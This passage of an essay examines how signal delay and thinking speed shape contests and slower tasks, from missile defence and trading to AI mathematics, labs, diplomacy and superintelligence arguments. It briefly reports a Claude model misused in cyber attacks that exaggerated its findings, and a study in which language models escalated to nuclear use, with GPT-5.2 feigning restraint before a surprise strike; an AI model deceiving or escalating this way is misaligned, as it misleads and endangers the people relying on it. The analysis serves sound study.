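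Britain's inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot computer had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they completed Boyd's loop in time but acted on the wrong classification. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have corrected its classification as the aircraft's path changed.

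In principle, a fast mind elsewhere could have used that minute to check flight plans, radio traffic and other radars, but the battery's crew couldn't have asked it to. They were working alone because much of their communications equipment hadn't arrived. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed as well. More speed at either end would have helped only if someone had first supplied the missing information.

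Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show how hard it is to choose the right amount of caution. In May 1987, the crew of the American frigate *Stark* were slow to treat an Iraqi jet as a threat, and its two missiles killed 37 of them. In July 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although they had several minutes to decide and their ship's computer showed it climbing. A faster loop helps only a side whose orientation is sound. Boyd argued something close to this, though people often quote him differently.

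### Defending computer networks

In cyber defence, both sides act on computers and don't have to move anything physical, so working from the other side of the world adds a delay of only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per exchange. That delay would be hopeless in a trading race, but network intrusions take much longer.

The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from the first computer they break into to a second one. It reported an average of 29 minutes for 2025, down from 48 minutes a year earlier, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. The figures cover only intrusions CrowdStrike saw, and the company sells quick defences, but even a large error wouldn't change how these times compare with signal delays. If a defender needs ten exchanges with the network to find and isolate the intruder, the signals take about 3 seconds in total to travel from the far side of the Earth and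 back. From the Moon they would take 26 seconds, which is nearly all the time available in the fastest case but less than 2 per cent of the average. From Mars at its nearest, the defender would have time for only four exchanges before an average intruder reached a second computer.

Thinking time matters far more on Earth. If a human analyst needs 10 minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, a mind a hundred times faster could decide in 6 seconds, from any country. Of the contested tasks considered here, cyber defence best suits a fast mind at a distance.

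AI systems already work at this pace in both cyber attack and cyber defence. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, often making several requests a second, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Its output also exaggerated its findings and sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so people had to check the results. In August 2025, the US research agency DARPA held a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists repaired about two-thirds of the planted flaws and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair.

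A repaired program protects nobody until its users install it. A hospital may spend ten days testing an update and waiting for a quiet night to restart its machines, so cutting the 45 minutes to nothing would save 0.3 per cent of the total time. An attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval, so faster AI may help attackers more than defenders wherever installation is slow. Defenders can narrow this gap by automating some updates and emergency measures, such as disconnecting a suspicious laptop.

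### When speed makes things worse

Automatic action can also spread a mistake before anyone notices it. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had built its system to distribute protection against new attacks quickly, so the fault spread quickly too. It has since released such updates in stages, which delays protection but gives it a chance to stop a faulty update before it reaches every customer.

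Financial markets have had similar accidents. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Critics blame high-speed trading for this Flash Crash (Chicago Booth Review), while its defenders say it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in (Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). Both can be right, since high-speed trading may make markets work better on most days and worse on a few. During the crash, an automatic rule at CME stopped trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover when trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider anything, but long enough for a mind on the Moon to see the price and send an order.

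Some exchanges deliberately delay messages. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre that adds 350 microseconds, so it can update certain prices before a fast trader can exploit them. Several other exchanges, including Cboe and the London Metal Exchange, have proposed delays. Regulators haven't reached a broad consensus on such measures, according to Aquilina and colleagues.

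Budish, Cramton and Shim propose a more thorough change called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and process them together at a single price. Traders within a batch would compete on price instead of arrival time. A trader slower by δ seconds would miss a batch that faster rivals catch only if the news came in the last δ seconds of that batch. With batches of 100 milliseconds, a trader 46 microseconds behind would be too late about once in 2,000 times. A trader 60 milliseconds behind would be too late 60 per cent of the time, and a trader on the Moon would be too late every time.

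In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because the market could absorb larger orders without a big change in price. They also traced stability problems in continuous markets to the false assumption that computers and communications are infinitely fast. In a model from Fricke and Gerig's *Too Fast or Too Slow?* (2015), a working paper on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website, the best batch length depends on how much the share's price moves, how often people trade it and how closely its value follows that of other assets.

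Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, warned in *Army of None* (2018) that automated weapons could produce a "flash war", in which two countries' systems respond to each other in ways neither country intended and the fighting escalates before people understand what started it. He pointed out that no authority can call a pause between enemies the way one can halt trading on a stock market. A missile strike also cannot be reversed afterwards, whereas exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the Flash Crash.

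The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that leaders who expect to lose quickly to an opponent fighting at machine speed may strike first in a crisis or hand more decisions to their own machines. He also saw reasons for restraint, because commanders want weapons they can control and are unlikely to trust a system that might start a war by accident. But countries have difficulty reassuring each other, since inspectors can't easily tell from looking at a weapon how much of its behaviour depends on a human operator.

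Fast defences may sometimes reduce the pressure on leaders, because a country that can shoot down the first few missiles has less need to retaliate before it knows who fired them. No automated exchange has yet started a war, so the argument that a flash war could happen rests largely on the comparison with markets. The Patriot incidents support part of that argument, because in them a machine's error led to deaths within a minute. But all three happened in a war that people had already chosen to fight.

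## Cases where seconds rarely matter: mathematics, simulation, research and diplomacy

Most work is less urgent than intercepting a missile or trading on a stale price before a rival does. A mathematician usually loses nothing by getting an answer a day later, and the same is often true of a chemist or an ambassador. If the classification is right, distance should add a single round trip to a self-contained task, make a modelled task slightly less accurate, and lengthen every round of a task done in rounds. Records of real work can be used to check these predictions and to estimate how much time a faster thinker could save.

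### Solving problems without a network connection

Mathematics is the standard example of a self-contained task, and AI systems got much better at it in 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. The record in late 2025 was 13 per cent. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, also from Epoch AI, reports 38 per cent for a later model. Epoch corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected test, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

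OpenAI paid for the test and had access to 28 of the 48 problems that counted towards the earlier scores, which might have given its models an advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 25 per cent of the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The people who wrote these problems already know the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a harder test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the first run, five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in 15 and 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

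*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that the models worked on a computer with no network access, using algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. This set-up comes close to an experiment on self-contained tasks. A computer on Mars could have made the same attempts. With the planet at its farthest, the signal's round trip would have added about 5 per cent to the time taken by the 15-hour solution.

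Astra failed on the other 66 problems because it ran out of budget before finding a proof that passed. Epoch then gave it more money and more attempts, and it solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. Of the five problems it solved, it solved one in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three. A faster mind could therefore gain by making more attempts as well as by finishing sooner.

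The models needed an outside check on their proofs, but Lean is software and can run wherever the mind does. A mind on Mars that needed a thousand trial runs could spend a month waiting for signals if the only copy of Lean were on Earth, and a local copy would remove that wait.

### Waiting for other mathematicians

Larger projects have needed more human involvement. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to the famous problem of whether the equations that describe fluid motion allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI, a group of about 10,000 AI agents found such a case 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

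The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff stepped in several times to move agents over from other problems, switch to a further-trained version of the model, and pass useful ideas between groups of agents. If they stepped in ten times and the agents stopped to wait for each instruction, a link to Mars would have added at most about seven and a half hours.

The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, roughly one per agent every 20 minutes. They could have kept up that exchange almost as well if some of them had been on the Moon and the rest on Earth. With Mars at its farthest, getting a reply from there would have taken more than twice the usual interval between an agent's messages.

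In October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results needed only one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which is not a measure of elapsed time.

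Much of this work still lacks an independent check. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of an error in a plus or minus sign. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

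People still have work to do after a proof passes in Lean. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. The code may also differ from the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code don't match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. OpenAI has also kept a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of particle physics private while five physicists decide whether it is correct.

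Outsiders can find it hard to tell how thoroughly a proof has been checked. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. Three days later, the newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement is the right one. Both reports could be true if the specialists had checked only that the code runs. Alpöge chose the approach, and he admits that he doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude supplied.

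Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, calls the problem "apparently" solved and has a long review process. By late November, mathematicians had been studying OpenAI's proof for eleven weeks. The agents' search and the Lean check had taken less than four and a half days, so a faster AI system could not have saved more time than that.

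Finding a proof is a self-contained task, but persuading mathematicians to accept it is a task in rounds whose pace they set. Faster thinking could even lengthen the wait, because a system that produces 722 manuscripts at once gives its reviewers more to read.

### How measurements enter a weather forecast

The Navier–Stokes equations also underlie weather forecasting, but solving the million-dollar question won't tell anyone whether it will rain tomorrow. A forecaster also has to know what the atmosphere is doing now. Forecasting centres estimate this by data assimilation, which combines measurements with the previous forecast:

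1. The centre takes the forecast it made several hours ago for the present moment.
2. It collects new measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations.
3. It works out what each instrument should have read if the old forecast were right, and compares this with the real reading.
4. It adjusts the model's atmosphere to reduce the differences, trusting the more accurate measurements more.
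5. It runs the model forward from the adjusted state to produce the next forecast.

For a single temperature, the adjustment is simple. Let *f* be the forecast and *o* the observation, with typical errors σ*f* and σ*o* that are independent of each other. The best estimate is

*f* + *w*(*o* − *f*), where *w* = σ*f*² / (σ*f*² + σ*o*²).

Suppose the forecast is 10 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 13 °C with a typical error of 1 degree. Then the weight given to the reading, *w*, is 0.8, and the best estimate is 12.4 °C, with a typical error of about 0.9 degrees. If the reading is several hours old and its typical error has grown to 2 degrees, *w* falls to 0.5 and the estimate's typical error rises to about 1.4 degrees. A faster computer would produce the same two estimates, because computing speed doesn't change the error in the forecast or the reading.

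### A slow model and a lack of measurements

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had both problems when he made the first numerical weather forecast, published in 1922. He spent about six weeks calculating by hand how the air pressure over part of central Europe had changed during six hours in May 1910. He got a rise of 145 hectopascals, more than the difference between a deep storm and a fine day, but the real pressure had hardly changed.

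A modern computer could do Richardson's arithmetic in an instant but would get the same absurd rise in pressure. The error came mainly from small inaccuracies in the winds in his starting data. The meteorologist Peter Lynch later repeated the calculation with smoothed starting data and got a realistic result.

AI models have removed most of the remaining computing time in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, presented in 2023, was trained on 39 years of weather data and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, while a conventional forecast took about an hour on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines. GraphCast was also more accurate on 90 per cent of the 1,380 measures its developers used. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025.

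Saving an hour improves a forecast of large weather patterns only slightly. If errors in these patterns double every two days, they grow by about 1.5 per cent in an hour, so starting with data an hour newer reduces the error by about that much. A centre benefits more from being able to run many more forecasts from slightly different starting points, which shows how uncertain the weather is. But for a thunderstorm, an hour could determine whether the forecast is useful at all.

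GraphCast and the European model both start from an estimate of the atmosphere that conventional data assimilation produces. Aardvark Weather, presented in 2025 by a team led from the University of Cambridge, replaces that step as well. It turns raw observations into a forecast in about a second, but it still needs the observations.

Experiments that withhold data show how much forecasts depend on them. The European Centre correctly predicted several days ahead that Hurricane Sandy would turn towards New Jersey in October 2012. When its researchers repeated the forecast without data from satellites that pass over the poles, the predicted storm stayed out at sea. In another experiment at the Centre, leaving out all aircraft reports made short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising height up to 15 per cent worse. Losing those reports became a practical concern in the spring of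 2020, when the pandemic grounded most flights.

A mind on Mars could forecast the Earth's large-scale weather nearly as well as one on Earth, if it received all the data. Limited bandwidth could delay the forecast more than signal travel time. The best radio links from Mars carry a few megabits a second. If each forecast needed 100 gigabytes of observations, sending them at 5 megabits a second would take about 44 hours, while the signal takes at most 22 minutes to cross. Doing the data assimilation on Earth and sending only a compressed result would shorten the wait.

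### Six rounds in an automated laboratory

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that computation alone can test an idea in mathematics, but testing one in biology takes an experiment. The project it describes connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the American company Ginkgo Bioworks. It aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the working parts of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed chemical mixtures, the robots made them and measured the results, and GPT-5 used the data to propose more.

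OpenAI reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. Once GPT-5 had access to a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, it needed three rounds to beat the previous lowest cost. According to R&D World, one gram of the test protein cost $422 to make by the end, 40 per cent less than the previous best. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that each litre of mixture also yielded 27 per cent more protein.

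R&D World reports that the project took six months, an average of about a month per round. A cell-free reaction usually takes hours, so most of each month presumably went on preparing plates, supplying chemicals, fixing problems and waiting for machines. If GPT-5 needed an hour per round, an infinitely fast model that made the same choices would have finished the project only six hours sooner. Running GPT-5 on Mars would have added at most four and a half hours.

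If human scientists had directed the same robots and needed three days of thought per round, the project would have taken about 200 days instead of 182, so an infinitely fast mind could have cut it by 9 per cent. If the laboratory had returned each set of results in two days, the same scientists would have needed 30 days and an infinitely fast mind 12. Faster thinking becomes more valuable as laboratories get faster. But nobody gave human scientists the same robots and number of tests, so the project doesn't show how much of the lower cost came from GPT-5's choices.

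### Running experiments in parallel

Ginkgo's chief executive credits the result to running experiments around the clock and testing a hundred hypotheses in parallel, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*. Parallel testing saved a lot of time, because testing 36,000 mixtures one at a time, at four hours each, would take more than 16 years.

How many rounds parallel tests can save depends on the question. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which an enzyme stops working, and there are *n* possible answers in order. If the chemist runs *k* tests at once, spread evenly over the range, they divide it into *k* + 1 parts and show which part contains the answer. With accurate tests, the number of rounds is then

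*N* = ln *n* / ln(*k* + 1), rounded up.

The table assumes 1,024 possible answers and a month per round.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 months |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 months |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 2 months |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 1 month |

A chemist with enough equipment can therefore save time by using more materials, without thinking any faster. The work still takes at least a month, because the enzyme has to be tested at least once.

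Better thinking helps by making each experiment more informative. If theory could rule out three-quarters of the temperatures beforehand, a chemist who runs one test at a time would need 8 rounds instead of 10. The saving is much larger when the possibilities have no useful order. Ruling out three-quarters of 1,024 unrelated catalysts that have to be tested one by one would save 768 tests. GPT-5's search probably fell between these cases, since similar mixtures often behave similarly but ingredients can also interact in surprising ways.

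### What sets the length of a clinical trial

A new medicine usually goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works and the right dose, and phase 3 compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of patients. Regulators then review the results. If the phases take one, two and three years, the review takes one, and the company spends half a year planning before each of the last three steps, the process takes eight and a half years. An infinitely fast planner would save a year and a half, or 18 per cent, and if that planner were on Mars, four round trips of messages would add at most 3 hours.

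Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows that testing can take months even when the design takes almost no time. Chinese scientists made the virus's genetic sequence public in January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the vaccine's design two days later. They could do this because researchers had done much of the thinking beforehand, over years of studying related viruses. The first volunteer received a dose in March, phase 3 began in late July, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Design took about 0.6 per cent of the eleven months from sequence to authorisation.

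Some of the waiting was biological. Volunteers in phase 3 received two doses 28 days apart, and the researchers started counting infections two weeks after the second, so no participant could contribute evidence in the first 42 days. They then had to wait for enough of the 30,000 volunteers to catch the virus. More volunteers, or a faster-spreading epidemic, would have shortened that wait. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, which reasoning could not have supplied.

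Vaccine makers saved time mainly by starting later trial phases before they had finished analysing earlier ones and by making millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The British RECOVERY trial saved time by comparing several Covid-19 treatments with the same group of patients on ordinary care. Within three months of enrolling its first patient, it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

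For most drugs, choosing better candidates to test would save more than planning faster. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market. If a better thinker could raise that to one in five, a company would need to test an average of five drugs per success instead of ten. Each failure avoided could save years of work and the time of many volunteers. Better thinking alone may not achieve this, because many drugs fail for reasons that nobody discovers until people take them.

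### Treaty talks

A negotiator can't run copies of the other side in parallel or simulate its responses with any confidence. More than 150 countries took part in the United Nations conference that produced the 1982 convention on the law of the sea. The conference held eleven sessions over more than eight years, and much of the work happened between sessions, when delegates went home to consult their governments.

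Those governments had to satisfy other people. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain both with each other and with their own parliaments, ministries and interest groups. Suppose a fisheries minister needs two months to persuade fishermen to accept a new boundary. A mind that drafts the perfect boundary in a second will still have to wait two months. It might shorten the talks by predicting which boundary the fishermen would accept, but sending twenty alternatives would give the minister more to explain.

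A deadline can speed up these consultations without making the task contested. The Uruguay Round of world trade talks began in 1986, and its main bargaining ended on 15 December 1993, when the US president's special authority to submit a deal to Congress was about to expire. Missing the date would have hurt all the governments, and none could have collected the benefits by moving a few hours before the others.

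### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. On 22 October, President John F. Kennedy demanded their removal and ordered a naval blockade. According to the US State Department, his letter that day was the first of many direct and indirect messages between the two governments during the crisis.

A long letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested a settlement took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full, including coding and translation. Kennedy's advisers were still discussing their answer on 27 October when Khrushchev made a second, tougher offer, which also required the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. The Soviet leadership feared an invasion of Cuba, so it broadcast this letter on the radio instead of waiting for translation and the telegraph, as the website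 JFK: The Last Speech describes.

The rounds formula shows why the link mattered so much. Suppose each message took 12 hours and each government needed 6 hours to decide on a reply. One full exchange would then take 36 hours, so the two leaders could complete only four in the six days between Kennedy's demand and Khrushchev's acceptance. Instant decisions by Kennedy would have cut an exchange only to 30 hours, while instant messages would have cut it to 12. A radio signal from Mars takes about 22 minutes to reach Earth when the planet is farthest away, so a negotiator there with a good link to Moscow could have exchanged messages with Khrushchev faster than Kennedy did.

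The delay was dangerous because either side could act before the next message arrived. American forces were preparing to attack Cuba within days. On 27 October, Soviet officers there shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess whether Khrushchev had ordered it. The officers were in effect local delegates whose instructions didn't suit the situation. A faster thinker in Moscow couldn't have stopped them without first hearing about the plane.

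Hours mattered less once Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. Even in the letter he had rushed to broadcast by radio, he had proposed two or three weeks, or a month at most, for carrying out a deal, according to a US State Department record. Talks about the details continued in New York, Havana and elsewhere. A meeting between Kennedy and a Soviet deputy foreign minister on 9 January 1963 in effect closed them, according to the Wilson Center. The task had been contested for about a week, then became an ordinary one carried out in rounds.

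The two governments agreed on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link, which began working that August. HISTORY.com's *United States and Soviet Union agree to establish a nuclear “hot line”* (2009) explains that the crisis had shown the need for nearly instant communication at any hour. EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* also connects the link with the dangers of delay during the crisis. The link sent written text between teleprinters, though it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Writing gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think, so the designers could speed up delivery without putting the same pressure on decisions.

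### What it helps to be in the room for

The settlement also depended on a private conversation. On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in Washington and told him that the American missiles would leave Turkey within months, but that the United States could not say so publicly. A letter with that promise might have leaked and angered America's allies. Dobrynin could also report how tired and worried Robert Kennedy looked, which gave Moscow a reason to believe his warning that time was short.

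Meeting a leader in person doesn't guarantee good judgement of him. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and came home believing he could rely on Hitler's word. Someone who had only read Hitler's speeches might have judged him better.

Trust between two negotiators does not bind their governments. In July 1982, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, took a walk in the mountains near Geneva and worked out a compromise on nuclear missiles in Europe. They might not have been so frank over a recorded link. Both governments rejected the plan, and they did not sign a treaty on the missiles until 1987. A remote mind could gain some of the advantages of meeting in person by employing a local ambassador, but the ambassador would need enough freedom to respond to whatever came up on such a walk.

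### Simulated crises with deadlines

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play both sides of 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in three of the crises a model faced a copy of itself. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

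Nine games had no explicit deadline but ended after at most 40 turns. The scenario set a time limit in the other twelve. The table leaves out the games between copies.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than any other model. It usually held back in games without one, and its opponents learned they could escalate safely, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the time limit. Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

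The evidence that deadlines caused this change is suggestive but thin. If deadlines had no effect and the games were independent, a difference in GPT-5.2's results at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time. Payne also points out that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would play the same scenario with and without a deadline. The results also don't show how human leaders would have behaved. Payne cites earlier work in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

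The deadlines were also set in turns, not minutes, so a model lost nothing by thinking slowly. In one game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then ordered a large nuclear attack on the last turn. The simulation's random accidents turned that attack into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. Both sides moved at the same time, so Gemini had no message to react to, and thinking a thousand times faster would have helped only if it had led to a better prediction.

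## Arguments about whether faster thought gives strategic advantage

No mind yet thinks thousands of times faster than people at every kind of work, so there is no record of what one could achieve. Writers who ask whether it would gain a strategic advantage, a lasting ability to get its way against opponents, have to argue from physics, history and partial examples. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, noting that groups of people have repeatedly exploited fairly small leads in science, technology and planning. But a lead in thinking speed is useful only once it produces inventions, plans or timely actions, and people disagree about how much the outside world slows that down.

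### Distance as a fast mind would experience it

While a mind with speed factor *s* waits for a signal with round-trip time *D*, it could do as much thinking as a human does in time *sD*. The table gives this subjective delay for two values of *s*.

| Where the other party is | Round trip | Subjective delay at 1,000 times human speed | Subjective delay at a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m away by fibre | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
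| 10,000 km away by fibre | 0.1 s | 1.7 minutes | 28 hours |
| On the Moon | 2.6 s | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| On Mars, at its nearest | 6.2 min | 4.3 days | 12 years |
| On Mars, at its farthest | 44.6 min | 31 days | 85 years |

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, drew the engineering conclusion that a very fast system should be small or avoid long-range communication. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that fast minds that often work together might move into the same building. Milan quotes Bostrom's estimate that a millionfold speed-up would fit a thousand years of intellectual work into one working day. A colleague 10,000 km away by fibre could answer almost 300,000 messages one after another in an eight-hour day, but the fast mind would wait more than a subjective day for each reply.

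Jacob Cannell extended the argument in 2011, noting that to a mind sped up a millionfold, light would seem to travel only about 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of an airliner. He argued from history that languages and cultures drift apart when news travels slowly compared with how fast people have new ideas. He concluded that very fast minds would split into many separate cultures, be hard to govern centrally, and have little reason to expand into space.

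Keith Henson, a campaigner for space settlement, made a similar case in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He assumed that people won't tolerate more than two subjective seconds of delay in conversation, which at a millionfold speed-up keeps them within 300 metres of one another. If each mind occupies a 10 cm cube and the cubes cover the surface of a sphere 300 metres across, the community has about 28 million members. Each further tenfold speed-up divides the sphere's diameter by ten and its surface area by a hundred, so at 100 million times human speed only 2,800 minds could live together. Some of Henson's other figures are wrong. He gives the subjective wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit as 2,169 years, but it is about 63.

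The economist Robin Hanson accepts the physics but expects a less drastic result. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy run by "ems", computer copies of particular human brains. An em running at 1,000 times human speed reacts in about a tenth of a millisecond. Light can travel 15 km and back in that time, so ems at this speed can meet naturally in virtual reality if they are within 15 km of each other. Hanson expects most ems to crowd into a few big cities, with faster ems in the centres, although the very fastest would often be on the edges. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are now, partly because a leader could run faster than everyone else, whereas Cannell had drawn the opposite political conclusion from the same speed-up.

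In *Henson On Ems*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that running a million times faster should also cost about a million times more, so few ems could afford it. He added that people maintained integrated cultures when messages took weeks to arrive, and that the size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour than on how far away they can talk to each other.

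A fast mind can also wait by pausing, slowing itself down or, as one of Henson's readers suggested, managing a thousand projects at once. It could also put more into each message, so that one exchange replaces ten. That takes bandwidth, which also shrinks from a fast mind's point of view. A gigabit link gives a mind running a million times faster than a human only a thousand bits per subjective second. Engineers can add bandwidth by laying more cables, but this won't make replies arrive any sooner.

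The physics shows that fast minds which talk constantly have good reason to live close together. It doesn't show that a distant fast mind is weak against people, who gain nothing from its boredom while it waits for signals. The break-even rule requires the transit time *D* to be less than the rival's thinking time, however long *D* feels to the distant mind. Faster thought therefore makes distance matter less if only the distant mind has it, but more if its rival is fast too. Against a person who needs ten seconds to decide, an infinitely fast mind can win from well beyond the Moon. If the local rival thinks 1,000 times faster than that person, it decides in 10 milliseconds, and the distant mind has to be within 1,000 km by fibre.

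### Slow sensors and heavy machines

Even a fast mind right beside its work has to use physical instruments. In *There is Plenty of Time at the Bottom* (2019), Sandberg argued that computing can still get much faster, but sensing and communication are already close to physical limits.

Thinking faster does not make a camera collect light any faster. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a pixel collects *n* of them on average, the count varies at random by about √*n*. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in a hundredth of a second therefore varies by about 1 per cent. If a faster mind takes pictures a thousand times as often, each pixel collects about 10 photons per picture, and its brightness varies by about 32 per cent. More light or a bigger lens would reduce this variation.

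Movement gets harder even more quickly. To move something a distance *x* in time *t*, speeding up for the first half and slowing down for the second, a machine has to accelerate it at

4*x*/*t*².

Moving a tool half a metre in a second takes an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Doing it in a tenth of a second takes 200, about 20 times the acceleration of gravity, and doing it in a millisecond takes 2 million, which few tools would survive.

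*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's suggestion that a fast mind might cope by being very tiny or living in a virtual world. Hanson calculates that the natural body for an em running at a thousand times human speed would be about a millimetre tall. A machine that size could assemble small parts quickly, but it couldn't lift a steel beam, and a million of them would still have to bring materials to the building site.

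Sandberg also pointed out that a controller can gain a lot all at once when it becomes fast enough. Simple feedback can't keep a one-metre pendulum upright if the delay exceeds about 0.45 seconds. Suppose a mind in New York controls such a pendulum in Sydney over a link with a round trip of 0.25 seconds. If the mind needs 0.3 seconds to think, the pendulum falls. If it thinks ten times faster, the total delay drops to 0.28 seconds and it can just about keep the pendulum up. Another tenfold speed-up saves less than 0.03 seconds. Faster thought wouldn't help a mind on the Moon, because the round trip alone takes longer than 0.45 seconds.

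The same sluggishness limits the effect of speed on a whole economy. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks, but says the ems' speed should add little to that growth. He attributes it mainly to factories that could produce new workers as quickly as other equipment.

### Whether thought can replace experiment

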